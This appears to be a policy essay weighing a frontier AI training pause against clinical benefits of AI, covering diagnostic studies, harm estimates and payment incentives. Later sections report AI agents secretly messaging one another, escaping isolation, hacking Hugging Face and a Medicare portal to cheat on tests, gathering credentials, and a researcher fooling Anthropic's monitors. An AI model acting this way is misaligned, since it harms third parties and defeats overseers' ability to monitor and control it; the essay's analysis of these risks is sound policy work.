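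Suppose both effects are real, and doctors find an adenoma in another 14 patients per 100 when the AI is on but miss another six per 100 when it is off. A hospital would still find adenomas in more patients than it did before AI if it used the program in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies. The loss of skill would matter most if the hospital had to switch the program off altogether, because its doctors would then find fewer adenomas than before they had AI.

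A wrong suggestion can also mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, even the most experienced read about 82% of mammograms correctly when the program's suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Sánchez cites another trial in which doctors who had been taught about AI's weaknesses still followed a language model's bad advice. Researchers in these experiments deliberately gave doctors wrong suggestions, far more often than a good program would. The Swedish radiologists could have been misled in the same way, but they still found more cancers with AI than without it. Over-reliance makes an inaccurate program much more dangerous, but it needn't cancel out the benefit of an accurate one.

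### General-purpose models on simulated patients

The evidence about general-purpose models is more relevant to a frontier pause. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it presented to the public in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose the next test. 박 (2026) reports the main results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, written for the Korean outlet iNews24.

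| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and web search | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical cases, drawn from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. Microsoft compared the system with generalist doctors, according to Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Microsoft estimated that diagnosis with MAI-DxO cost a half or a third as much as with existing systems.

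*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the research, describes the test. A doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case record and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. This is much closer to real practice than a multiple-choice exam, because choosing the right question is a large part of a doctor's job.

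The test is good evidence that the system can reason from accurate information to a diagnosis better than a generalist alone. But the gatekeeper answers every question clearly, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand the question or arrive unconscious. The journal also chooses puzzling cases with known answers. Hardly any of the patients are healthy, so the test can't show how often the system would wrongly suspect a rare disease in a healthy person. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data. As 박 notes, the American technology site TechCrunch objected that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, not to a lone generalist. The gap between MAI-DxO and a good hospital is therefore probably much smaller than the gap between 83% and 36%.

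Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center avoided some of these problems in a 2026 study of emergency triage. They gave one of OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models the written records of fewer than 80 emergency patients, as staff had entered them. Using the triage notes, which were written when staff knew least, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one about two-thirds of the time. Two experienced doctors reading the same notes did so about half the time. This result is more convincing than those from journal cases because real notes are messier. But a nurse had already questioned the patient and decided what to write down, and the model's answers didn't affect anyone's treatment.

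Neither study shows how many lives a better diagnosis would save. In 1,000 emergency cases like Microsoft's, MAI-DxO would correctly diagnose 330 more than the doctors would. But some of those 330 patients would have been correctly diagnosed a day later without harm, and some would have had an untreatable disease. Microsoft has started research with real patients at Beth Israel, which should be far more informative.

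MAI-DxO also improves existing models without any new training. In the 2025 version of the research, it raised the accuracy of ready-made models from several developers by an average of 11 percentage points. Because post-training enhancements like this need no new large training run, Microsoft could continue this work under a pause that covered only frontier training. The best simulated result for general-purpose AI is therefore partly evidence that developers can still get better results from the models they have.

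### General-purpose models in real clinics

A model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors use its answers well. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but a stronger model won't improve doctors' scores if they ignore it or ask it the wrong questions.

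Taj and colleagues searched for studies of AI in live care up to the end of May 2026, and this was the only language-model trial that met their criteria, though it did not involve patients. Their search covered only peer-reviewed work in adult general medicine, so it left out at least one important field study. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Some clinicians had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they felt better.

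That result is encouraging, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in it. The tool interrupted clinicians when something looked wrong, without their having to ask, which may be why it helped them more than GPT-4 helped the doctors in the trial. Fewer errors ought to mean fewer deaths. But most people who visit a clinic would recover whatever the clinician did, so only a far larger study could detect a difference in deaths.

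Many people already use AI for health advice without waiting for such a study. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) cites a KFF poll from March in which 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of these, 65% gave quick, immediate advice as a major reason. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who also manages health research for the US government, described two patients who sought care because ChatGPT told them to. One had sudden trouble speaking and writing while shopping, and the other turned out to have had a heart attack. ChatGPT may well have saved both of them. But a cardiologist sees the patients a chatbot sends to hospital and is less likely to hear about those it wrongly reassured.

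### The estimate of 795,000 serious harms

People who think AI could save a great many lives often start from the number of patients doctors misdiagnose. Newton uses an estimate from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) that 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability because of a missed or delayed diagnosis. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error*.

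Nobody counted these patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues took the number of Americans who develop a major vascular disease, infection or cancer each year (6.0 million, 6.2 million and 1.5 million) and multiplied it by the share who come to serious harm through a misdiagnosis, which they put at 4.4%. Since those three groups account for 75.8% of serious harm from diagnostic error in clinical studies, they then scaled the result up to cover all diseases:

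serious harms = (13.7 million × 0.044) ÷ 0.758 ≈ 795,000

They assumed that 46.7% of the people harmed die, which gives 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities. Their plausible range for the combined total is 598,000 to 1,023,000.

The weakest number is the 4.4%. It depends on how often a diagnostic error leads to serious harm, and Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, traced that rate to just 374 cases of harm among 1,216 errors in five studies. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall a mistake, and doctors probably remember the worst ones. Two others selected medical records that already showed signs of trouble. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably led to an underestimate. The three researchers also think the calculation should include only patients whose main diagnosis was one of the diseases in question,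 which lowers the total by about 30%, to 549,000. They still call the problem very large, and it would be very large even at half that figure.

They also object to the claim that the errors caused the harm. A patient whose doctor missed a cancer might have died of it anyway. Without a comparison group, researchers can say only that the error probably contributed. The estimate also leaves out harm from unnecessary tests and treatment, which AI could increase.

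Newman-Toker and colleagues found that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases of these diseases. In Microsoft's simulated emergency cases, doctors were wrong 53% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but such a large gap suggests that the simulation was much harder than ordinary practice, or that doctors lacked the colleagues and second looks that normally help them catch mistakes.

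### How much of that harm AI could prevent

AI prevents one of these harms only if it suggests the right diagnosis in time, a clinician acts on it, and earlier treatment changes the outcome. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the share of these harms that AI would prevent. The percentages below are invented because no study has measured the real ones for general medical care.

| | AI suggests the diagnosis in time | Clinician acts on it | Treatment changes the outcome | Serious harms prevented a year |
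|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 20% | 20% | 20% | about 4,400 of 549,000 |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 69,000 of 549,000 |
| Optimistic | 80% | 80% | 80% | about 407,000 of 795,000 |

A little under half of these would be deaths, so the middling row corresponds to about 32,000 lives saved a year, before subtracting any harm from AI's own mistakes. The trials so far do not support the optimistic row. Microsoft's results suggest that a good system could name the diagnosis most of the time if it had the facts, but many diagnostic errors happen because the facts are missing. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues list poor access to care and breakdowns in communication among the causes. The evidence on whether clinicians would act on AI's output is also discouraging. The doctors who used GPT-4 gained nothing from it, and the hospital staff acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts.

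Better diagnosis of strokes could bring large gains. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, Newman-Toker says that doctors miss only about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes, although each affects about a million Americans a year. Misdiagnosis seriously harms about 10% of stroke patients, compared with less than 1% of heart attack patients. If doctors recognised strokes as well as they recognise heart attacks, they could prevent some 90,000 serious harms a year. They got better at recognising heart attacks mostly through routine ECGs and blood tests, without AI, so better procedures might also prevent much of the harm from missed strokes.

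Narrow AI and chatbots would help different stroke patients. A program that finds strokes on brain scans can't help a dizzy patient who never gets a scan. A chatbot that asked the right questions at home might help that patient more, and Warraich's shopper may be an example. This is probably the best medical argument for general-purpose models, but the evidence for it consists of anecdotes and simulations.

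### Who pays for clinical AI

Even a tool that saves lives may not reach patients if hospitals lose money by using it. In October 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American non-profit that assesses health technology, published *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), PHTI concluded that AI will probably make American healthcare more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry act together.

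Most American insurers pay a fee for each service, so a hospital earns more by providing more services and billing for them more thoroughly. AI has therefore spread fastest in billing and claims, where it needs no regulator's approval and quickly pays for itself. Clinical AI often reduces revenue. A program that adjusts a patient's blood pressure treatment between appointments could prevent a stroke, but it earns the clinic nothing and may eliminate visits that the insurer would have paid for.

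Insurers could pay a fee each time a clinic uses AI, but PHTI expects that to increase spending sharply, because software can deliver an almost unlimited number of services at little extra cost. A fixed yearly sum per patient removes the incentive to run up fees, but does not reward clinics enough for the expense of reorganising their work. PHTI considers paying for better outcomes more promising, though it thinks no single method would suit every use. Its earlier report, *Payment for Clinical AI* (July 2026), argued that payment should lower the long-term cost of care without making patients worse off. The report also called for entirely new payment methods for AI that works largely by itself, such as a program that manages routine prescription refills.

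Besides the financial obstacles, PHTI found that standards of evidence and monitoring after deployment are too underdeveloped for buyers and regulators to tell which tools work. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes PHTI's plan to reform evidence, insurance coverage, payment and the delivery of care.

Doctors who develop AI also disagree about how the time it saves will be used. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health, a health technology company, told a conference in November that AI would bring doctors closer to their patients. Warraich asked why a health system would spend the saved time on longer conversations when it could see more patients. Jasik conceded that "our reimbursement system is the problem" and expected some patients to pay extra for a doctor's time.

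These incentives are partly specific to the United States. A public screening programme that employs its own radiologists saves money directly when they have 44% fewer scans to read. In American hospitals, a more capable frontier model would be subject to the same payment rules as existing models. If those rules are the reason clinical AI doesn't reach patients, a pause in training would cause fewer deaths than would be expected from the models' test scores, and hospitals would also save fewer lives with the AI they can already buy.

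## Whether the gravest dangers arise before or after release

A slowdown might lead to the deaths of some patients, so it is justified only if it prevents a greater danger. To do that, it must restrict the stage at which the danger arises. A release gate cannot stop a model from doing harm while its developer is still training or testing it, and people could go on misusing models already on sale even if training halted.

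### Five risks by stage

Most of the debate concerns five risks, which begin at different stages.

| Risk | Earliest stage | Effect of a release gate | Effect of a halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Training, once a model can act on computers | None until the developer wants to release the model | Prevents more capable models, but leaves existing ones running |
| Theft of weights | Training, once engineers save a capable copy | None | Adds no better weights to steal, but leaves the existing ones |
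| Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Release or theft | Keeps the most dangerous models from the public | None on models already available |
| Errors in ordinary use, such as clinical mistakes | Adoption | Small, unless the tests cover them | None, and delays models that might make fewer |
| Recursive self-improvement | Internal deployment | None | Stops the next large run, but not the research that prepares for it |

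The danger of theft begins during training, before a model is released. A thief with enough chips could run any copy saved during training, without the developer's safeguards. The theft would amount to a release that no regulator had approved. A model whose release a regulator has blocked is also more tempting to steal than one that anybody can rent.

Misuse is mostly a danger after release, because customers far outnumber the employees who could misuse a model before then. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement can both begin before release, but until 2026 the evidence for either was mostly theoretical.

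### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. The company had turned off its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and it had tried to keep the models off the internet.

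According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, during reinforcement learning. Agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) were supposed to work in isolation, but found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this behavior in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They accidentally cleared the messages while repairing a system, and testing resumed.

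By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere and attacked Hugging Face to get them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

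The agents were trying to cheat in a test. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, so the attack did not improve their scores. This was very different from an AI trying to take over. But one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and the agents went ahead. Some also abandoned their own tasks to gather passwords and access that might help the group, which is closer to what people who worry about loss of control predict.

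An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page, but it did so during OpenAI's own test, with its usual safeguards off.

The research model was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a ban on training models larger than those already on sale would have allowed it. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training reinforced the cheating. The dangerous behaviour therefore came at least partly from post-training.

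Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident does not seem to have been isolated, because Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models hacked real systems during tests before deployment.

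### The agent in the Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, on 18 June in America and early on 19 June in Canberra, another OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

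The agent was not a released product. Information Age describes it as an internal agent without the safeguards typical of public models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls it a research model. OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, which suggests it was training or testing the agent when the intrusion occurred. The incident is therefore evidence of danger before release. It leaves open whether a customer who asked ChatGPT about medical spending would have set off an attack.

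Keeping unproven systems out of clinics and off the market, as Physicians for AI Safety want, would not have prevented this intrusion. Their demand for openness about incidents is more relevant. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

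The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless criticised the company's response.

In one respect, this case is more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given the agents in that break-in a hacking test, so it had reason to expect hacking. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, which a regulator looking for dangerous experiments might not have thought to inspect.

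### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The best evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers.

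The published part of the measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose in two periods:

speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR's central estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, at which Anthropic would have made almost two years' progress in one. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period, they would have risen by 19 points a year since (invented figures). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

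METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of that speed-up, and is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the 80% figure is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that by about 1.6.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. According to METR, either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index also provides little information about messy work without a clear right answer.

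Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's overall judgement. This is easier because METR took no payment from Anthropic and could disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. But Anthropic wants governments to regulate AI self-improvement, so it should at least let a government see the full report.

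### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the finding is much more important than the attack on Hugging Face. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed.

Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress. If the growth in computing power stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

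speed of finding better methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain from using internal models.

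That agreement is encouraging for the theory, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR itself complained in May about Anthropic's use of a staff survey. Anthropic also reported a less subjective figure, that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

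Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the work, where AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the models' risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

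### Internal deployment as a separate stage

METR's finding supports treating internal deployment as a separate stage. Suppose a regulator takes 90 days to test a model for release, while the developer's staff already use it for research. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic could make as much progress in those 90 days as it used to make in about 170. A halt to large training runs would not stop this work either. Researchers could keep using their best model to find better methods through small experiments, then train a much stronger model when the halt ended. Only a rule about internal use, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes, addresses the problem directly.

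Internal deployment is also hard to judge from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies can run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power of an ordinary user. Testing what one customer could do with a model may therefore be a poor way to judge what its developer can do with it.

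Developers monitor their own agents, but the monitoring has weaknesses. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In a June progress report, METR (2026) explains that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, presumably because monitors can read a model's written reasoning. That protection would disappear if models learned to plan without writing the plans down.

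California's SB 53 requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but reporting does not slow the research done with those models. To slow it, a regulator would need to know which employees use a model for research and how much it helps them, and the company would have to supply that information.

### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

A company can double its pace without starting an endless chain of improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, but says that the company is "not there yet" and that such a system is not inevitable.

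The most practical objection is that ideas need testing. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster programmers just start waiting for computers sooner. They can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still need chips, electricity and clean data to run it. If a research project used to spend two-thirds of its time on labour and one-third waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast labour could only triple its pace.

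Cotra's model is more favourable to self-improvement than this, because it lets more labour make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through better-chosen experiments. It still implies steep diminishing returns. On the assumptions above, doubling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour and quadrupling it takes 49 times, and rising difficulty raises both numbers. AI might supply that much labour, since a company can copy a model far more cheaply than it can hire a scientist.

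Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI progress could speed itself up, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, an outcome often called an intelligence explosion.

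The second claim requires a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link has turned out much stronger than expected, because a modest improvement in models led to a large increase in labour. The evidence on the second link is weaker. Anthropic got a roughly twofold speed-up without running out of computing power for experiments. This refutes the most extreme versions of O'Shei's argument, but doesn't show that the company could reach a tenfold speed-up the same way. Davidson concludes that a shortage of chips could still stop the loop, and that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

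METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. Forecasters have also recently underestimated the acceleration. In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. By November, he was extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research starting in mid-2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

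The case for slowing internal deployment does not depend on an intelligence explosion, which the sceptics are probably right to say nobody has shown to be likely. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Even a lasting doubling of the pace of AI progress would halve the time that safety researchers, regulators and hospitals have to prepare for each new level of capability, unless AI speeds up their work as well.

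### Misuse of released models

Criminals and spies have used released models to attack victims. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. In November 2025, the company reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

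Both cases are over a year old, and today's models are far better at hacking. OpenAI cites an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to sustain long, complicated attacks. Defenders have the same models, so successful attacks may not become more common overall.

Threat reports like Anthropic's are limited because a developer can report only the misuse it detects and has an interest in appearing vigilant. The reports also cannot show how much the attackers would have achieved without AI. In the espionage case, the hackers had to check Claude's work because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or made things up. But these reports describe intentional harm to real victims, which neither of the OpenAI incidents involved.

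Both companies learn about misuse partly because customers' requests pass through their computers. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, the developer has no logs to check and no account to close. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of the Hugging Face agents.

The public evidence on AI and biological weapons comes mostly from tests rather than attacks. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. That danger arises once outsiders can use the model without its safeguards, through a release, a jailbreak or a theft. A lack of attacks so far would be less reassuring than for cybercrime, because a single successful biological attack could kill millions.

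Most of the harm people have already suffered came from the release and use of models, including the extortion of hospitals and the ordinary errors that patients and nurses complain about. The dangers that could kill nearly everyone could arise before or after release. An engineered pandemic would most likely follow a model's release or theft, but loss of control could begin inside an AI laboratory, as a small version of it did in 2026.

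### What each position must concede

People who want to halt frontier training while spreading existing models have to accept that existing models aren't harmless. They also can't rely on a limit on the size of training runs, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was about as large as one already on sale. A pause would have to restrict reinforcement learning to stop a model like that, and internal research use to slow self-improvement. These restrictions would make their policy much more intrusive than the one in the 2023 letter.

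Critics who want to restrict deployment have good evidence of misuse and error. But neither OpenAI incident supports keeping AI out of hospitals, because the agents that caused them lacked safeguards that the public versions have. Critics worried mainly about such incidents should ask for rules on training and testing.

Supporters of a release gate have the most to concede. On 26 June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, agents inside the company were gaining administrator access to one of its internal systems, and the gate did not affect them. A gate could even add to the danger, because testers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do. The Hugging Face incident happened during such a test. Londoño proposes fixing the test environments, which is sensible and much cheaper than a pause. But OpenAI believed its environment was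 secure, and the agents got out again within days of the first repair. A release gate therefore needs safety rules for testing, and those rules govern development.

Opponents of any slowdown can fairly point out that the two intrusions did little lasting damage and that OpenAI responded without a court order. It locked away the research model's weights, delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs and tightened its security. But these opponents rely on existing law to deal with harms as they arise, and a government cannot apply the law to an intrusion it does not know about. Australia did not detect the intrusion in its Medicare portal and learned of it from OpenAI. The Australian government now intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

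## Whether the line between development and deployment can be held

Companies have already held back development for a few weeks at a time while keeping their products available. Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November and left its products on sale. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and its customers could still use ChatGPT. A slowdown lasting a year or more would be harder to confine to development. Companies can improve a finished model without another large training run, and the money it earns helps pay for the next run. A finished model also needs repairs, which can be hard to tell from development.

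### How existing models keep improving

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that a ban on large training runs might miss much of the danger. Post-training enhancements, such as better fine-tuning, new tools and longer reasoning, can make a model more capable without such a run. Karnofsky thought nobody could rule out one of these enhancements making the best models of 2023 catastrophically dangerous. A stolen model could also become more dangerous long after the theft.

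Later evidence supports the worry about size, though not yet the worry about catastrophe. OpenAI released GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both in 2024. The Rupture Brief reports figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that give both models a log-perplexity of about 0.904, so their base models were about equally good at predicting text. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The gap arose after pretraining, and a limit on perplexity would have treated the two models alike.

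Ivanov's November 2026 LessWrong post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives a broader estimate. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress. METR put Anthropic's recent speed-up at a factor of 1.9, so halving the present pace would return it to about what it was before the speed-up, and few people considered that pace slow at the time.

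The real figure could be higher or lower. Companies forbidden to pretrain would put more money and talent into post-training, as Kaplan also expects. But developers of open-weight models can train on the answers of stronger closed models, and during a pause there would be no stronger ones to learn from.

Medical assistants could keep improving during a ban on large training runs, which is fairly good news for patients. But such a ban would also improve safety less than its supporters hope. A government that wanted to stop most of the progress would have to restrict post-training too, the kind of development hospitals are most likely to need.

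### Money and data from customers

In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Customers pay for part of this, and much of the rest comes from investors who expect the number of customers to grow.

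Hospitals contribute very little of the money that pays for frontier training, and letting them use more AI would hardly change that. At the earlier price of 4.4 cents a note, drafting a note for each of a billion consultations a year would bring in $44 million, about 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly computing bill. To cut off the money, a government would have to restrict much bigger markets, presumably starting with software development, which would cost far more than a halt to training.

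Customers also supply training data. When a doctor corrects a note that a model drafted, the developer gets an example of a better one. A developer could also buy training data that it asked an outside customer to generate with its model. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, proposes to stop both practices by forbidding frontier companies to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data.

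That rule would make models used in medicine harder to improve. Doctors' corrections are a good way to find a model's errors, but the developer would need an exemption to train those errors away. Without one, it could still use the corrections to test the model and to write better instructions for it.

### The repairs that deployed models need

Much of the work of maintaining a clinical product doesn't involve training the model. If the recommended dose of a drug changes, the vendor can add the new guideline to the documents supplied to the model. Engineers can fix a security flaw in the surrounding software without changing the model's weights.

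Other repairs do need training. In June, Anthropic had to train a new classifier before the US government would let Fable 5 back on the market. A safety rule against all training would have kept the model off sale. Narrow medical AI needs retraining too. A mammography program may become less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners, and the maker would have to train it on images from the new ones.

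Hospitals also depend on the developer to keep an old model running. During a pause, the developer would have less reason to retire one, since it would have no successor to sell. But a company that had borrowed heavily against future models might go bankrupt, and clinics would then lose a service that the pause was supposed to spare. A government could require developers to arrange for another company to take over the models on which hospitals rely. However, each additional company that holds the weights gives thieves another target, so the government should choose that company carefully.

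### How use could grow during a pause

Existing models would probably spread during a pause even if nobody improved them, because using them keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

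Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of a 10-fold to 1,000-fold fall a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.2-fold fall on a second. Thirteen-fold is a reasonable middle figure for recent years.

That rate is probably faster than prices would fall during a pause. GPT-5.6 Luna was a newly trained model, and a strict pause would forbid its successors. Roodman and Bye also find that the price of any one level of performance falls quickly at first, but that two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. No new levels would appear during a pause, so the price declines for all existing levels would slow towards that rate.

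Cheaper computing sets a rough floor. Roodman and Bye put the fall in the price of AI at six times the rate for computing. Since 13 is about *e* to the power of 2.56, a sixth of that rate is

e^(2.56 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.5

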